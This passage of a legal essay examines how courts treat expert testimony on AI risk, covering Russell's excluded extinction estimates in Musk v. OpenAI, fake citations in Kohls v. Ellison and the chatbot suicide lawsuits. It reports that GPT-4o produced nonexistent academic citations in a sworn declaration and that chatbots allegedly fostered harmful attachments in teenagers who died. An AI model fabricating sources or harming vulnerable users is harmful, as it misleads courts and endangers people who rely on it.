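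Wazzan had given his own estimated range and explained how four factors led to it. He considered, for example, Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had discussed giving Musk in 2017. The judge wrote that she had to decide whether the method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with it. Relying on precedents older than the 2023 amendment, she left it to the jury to weigh the complaint that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. The amendment's drafters might have preferred a closer look, although she did examine his reasoning in some detail.

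An expert who presented a personal estimate of extinction risk in the same way might therefore get further than Russell did. If she divided the risk into steps, gave a probability for each, and said what evidence she had used, a judge could at least examine the steps. But she would have much less evidence to use, because several steps in any path to extinction have never happened, while the founders' emails and accounts provide a good deal of evidence about what Musk contributed. She would also have to overcome Rule 403, which was less of a problem for Wazzan because a startup valuation is less likely to frighten jurors.

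### The argument on April 30

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again during the trial, before jurors came in on April 30. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), he said it was ironic to keep the jury from hearing about risks that scientists accept. He argued, "We all could die because of AI," and called this the opinion of many experts worldwide. Many experts do hold that view, but their agreement that a risk exists would not have provided the missing support for any particular figure.

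This time Gonzalez Rogers gave a different reason, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She accepted that there were risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial about them, but she wouldn't let this one get sidetracked. She also noted that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, ABC News, 2026).

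Her April remarks concerned the scope of one lawsuit about a charity. They would not stop an expert from discussing extinction in a case mainly about the danger of AI. The objection in her March order could still come up in such a case, because percentages relayed from other people would be just as hard to defend.

The jury still heard about extinction from Musk. Explaining why he had wanted a counterweight to Google, he testified that AI could solve diseases and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone." His fears could help explain why he had founded and funded OpenAI, which was part of the dispute, whether or not they were justified. Russell's fourth opinion would have been evidence that the danger was real. Jurors may not always separate evidence of a witness's motives from evidence of the danger itself, particularly when the witness also predicts, as Musk did, that AI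 will be smarter than any human as soon as next year.

### What Russell and the other witnesses told the jury

Russell testified on May 4 about dangers that included racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, cybersecurity threats, misalignment, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. Most of his evidence about the future concerned competition. He said the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead, and that this "winner take all" contest was itself a threat to humanity.

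That last point comes close to the excluded opinion, but it describes how the race affects people's incentives and gives no probability of disaster. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Russell concluded there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI [artificial general intelligence] and safety". He did not testify about OpenAI's internal safety policies, and the company's lawyers used cross-examination to narrow the testimony's legal relevance. A general tension affects every AI company, including Musk's, so it couldn't show that OpenAI had broken a promise.

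AP reported that Russell's fee was $5,000 an hour. The Verge's live coverage, as copied in AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, gave $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that. Either rate could have made jurors more skeptical of him, if they react as mock jurors do, but Russell had been giving similar warnings for years without being paid by Musk.

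David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and another of Musk's experts, connected safety to the lawsuit more directly. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer said Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

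Schizer's opinion depended entirely on whether the jury found that those things had happened. He couldn't prove them and didn't claim to. If other witnesses proved them, his testimony explained why they mattered under the usual standards for nonprofits, which a forecast of extinction would not have done. In March the judge had also barred him from discussing Microsoft's conduct because his report didn't cover it.

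Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified as a fact witness. She had worked on the company's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. She described how OpenAI became more focused on products and how she learned in 2024 that her team would be dissolved. She also said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission "without that kind of work being done". Courts give ordinary witnesses some room to offer modest opinions like this one, which grew out of her own job.

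Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it and dismissed the case. Musk promised to appeal.

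The finding was about deadlines, so it doesn't show what jurors thought of Russell. The case is useful evidence of which testimony a judge will admit, but it can't show whether excluding the probabilities of extinction made any difference.

### Invented citations in *Kohls v. Ellison*

In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota had excluded an expert on AI for a simpler reason. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a maker of political parody videos and a state legislator challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with written declarations from two researchers, including Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception.

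Hancock's declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. He had signed it under penalty of perjury, but admitted that he had used GPT-4o to help draft it and had not noticed the errors. He stood by his conclusions about deepfakes. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let Ellison file a corrected one, because the false citations had destroyed Hancock's credibility with the court. She did not exclude the other researcher's declaration, by Jevin West of the University of Washington.

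Provinzino's concern was whether a court could trust Hancock. A judge who isn't a specialist depends on an expert to have read the studies he cites, and can't rely on him for the harder questions if he hasn't. Hancock's mistake has no bearing on whether deepfakes threaten elections. It also differed from Russell's difficulty, because the estimates Russell cited were real but he couldn't vouch for how others had reached them.

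The opposing side found the invented articles because it had a strong reason to check. A congressional witness can attach a long list of references to a written statement, and no one is responsible for checking them before senators question the witness.

### Suits over deaths, and a defense of necessity

Experts in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide testify about harm that has already happened, rather than forecasting whether AI will hurt anyone. They have to help a jury decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death and whether a safer design would have prevented it.

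Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, maker of the companion service Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway didn't rule on whether any expert was reliable. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could hear any expert testimony.

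The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. According to their complaint, the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims are about the chat logs, and both could be true. A psychiatrist would still have to explain how the conversations affected a boy who may already have been at risk, because the logs can't show that.

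California courts don't apply Rule 702, but they can also exclude speculative forecasts. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), an expert compared a small maker of dental implants with the industry's largest companies and claimed that it could have earned hundreds of millions of dollars if a university had tested its product properly. The state's supreme court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his figures as speculation. An expert who predicts what AI will do by comparing it with an earlier technology could face the same objection, unless he can show that the two are alike in the relevant ways.

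Criminal defendants have tried to raise the danger of human extinction from AI in a California court. Police arrested members of the group Stop AI after they blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The defendants planned to argue necessity, the defense that a person broke the law to prevent something worse. In November 2025, an investigator from the city's public defender's office served OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage at a public event. The subpoena called him as a witness but did not mean the court had allowed the necessity defense.

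In California, a defendant who claims necessity must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that there was no adequate legal alternative, and that they reasonably believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm. An AI expert could help show that the belief was reasonable by explaining why informed people fear extinction. An emergency is harder to show, because even a high probability of catastrophe within ten years doesn't establish that a protester had to block a door on a particular day. The lack of an adequate legal alternative is also hard to show, since opponents of AI can lobby, sue and testify.

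Climate protesters have had some success with similar arguments. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, and the trial judge barred him from arguing necessity. In *State v. Ward* (2019), an appeals court reversed his conviction, ruling that he should have been allowed to present his evidence to the jury. That ruling doesn't bind California, and Washington's version of the defense doesn't list an emergency as a separate requirement. The court also did not decide whether climate change justified what he did.

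### A brief with too many facts

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in Musk's case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and that one of the employees called Altman "a person of low integrity". *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* reports that the judge wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

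Her reason was sound when the question was whether Musk's claims were legally adequate. Because former employees know things that outsiders don't, their facts belong in testimony under oath, where OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them. Campbell's evidence reached the jury that way a year later.

The judge had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, while she was considering whether to block OpenAI's restructuring for the duration of the case. Encode's brief addressed that question. The different timing may explain the different result. Experts who file amicus briefs should therefore probably explain how their knowledge bears on the legal question, rather than describe what happened inside a company.

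### Experts who answer to the court

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, experts in English civil courts must help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Their reports must state that they understand this duty and have complied with it. If specialists disagree, the expert must also summarize the range of opinion and give reasons for their own view.

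That last requirement would have been useful in Musk's case. Under English rules, an expert who cited high estimates of the risk of extinction would also have had to mention that forecasters with good records had put the figure below 1 percent, and give reasons for thinking them wrong. The rule wouldn't have solved the problem with Russell's percentages, because an expert who declines to adopt any figure has no opinion about it to explain.

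Experts can sign a declaration and still be biased. The forensic psychologists who gave higher risk scores when they thought they worked for the prosecution probably believed they were being objective. English judges can address bias more directly by ordering the parties to share a single expert. They can also tell opposing experts to meet and write down where they agree and why they differ. Two AI researchers who did that might find that they accepted the same test results and disagreed only about whether stronger models would behave the same way.

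US federal judges have a similar power under Rule 706, which allows them to appoint an expert. Both sides may question the expert before and during the trial, and in most civil cases they share the expert's fee as the judge directs. The judge may tell jurors that the court appointed the expert, and the parties can still call their own experts. Few judges use the rule. In a survey published by the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about a fifth of respondents had ever appointed an expert, and most of them had done so just once.

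American judges seldom use the rule that lets them appoint their own experts, partly because lawyers expect to choose their own evidence and partly because jurors may defer to a witness who carries the judge's approval. But the rule has worked on a difficult scientific question. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the research. Two years later they reported that the research did not show that implants caused the immune diseases the plaintiffs had blamed on them.

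A panel on AI could do part of the same job by telling a judge what tests of current models show and which forecasts rest on data rather than judgment. It would have less evidence to review than Pointer's scientists, who could compare women with and without implants, because no such comparison exists for extinction. The judge would also have trouble finding members both sides trusted, since many of the people who know the most advanced models have worked for AI companies or campaigned against them.
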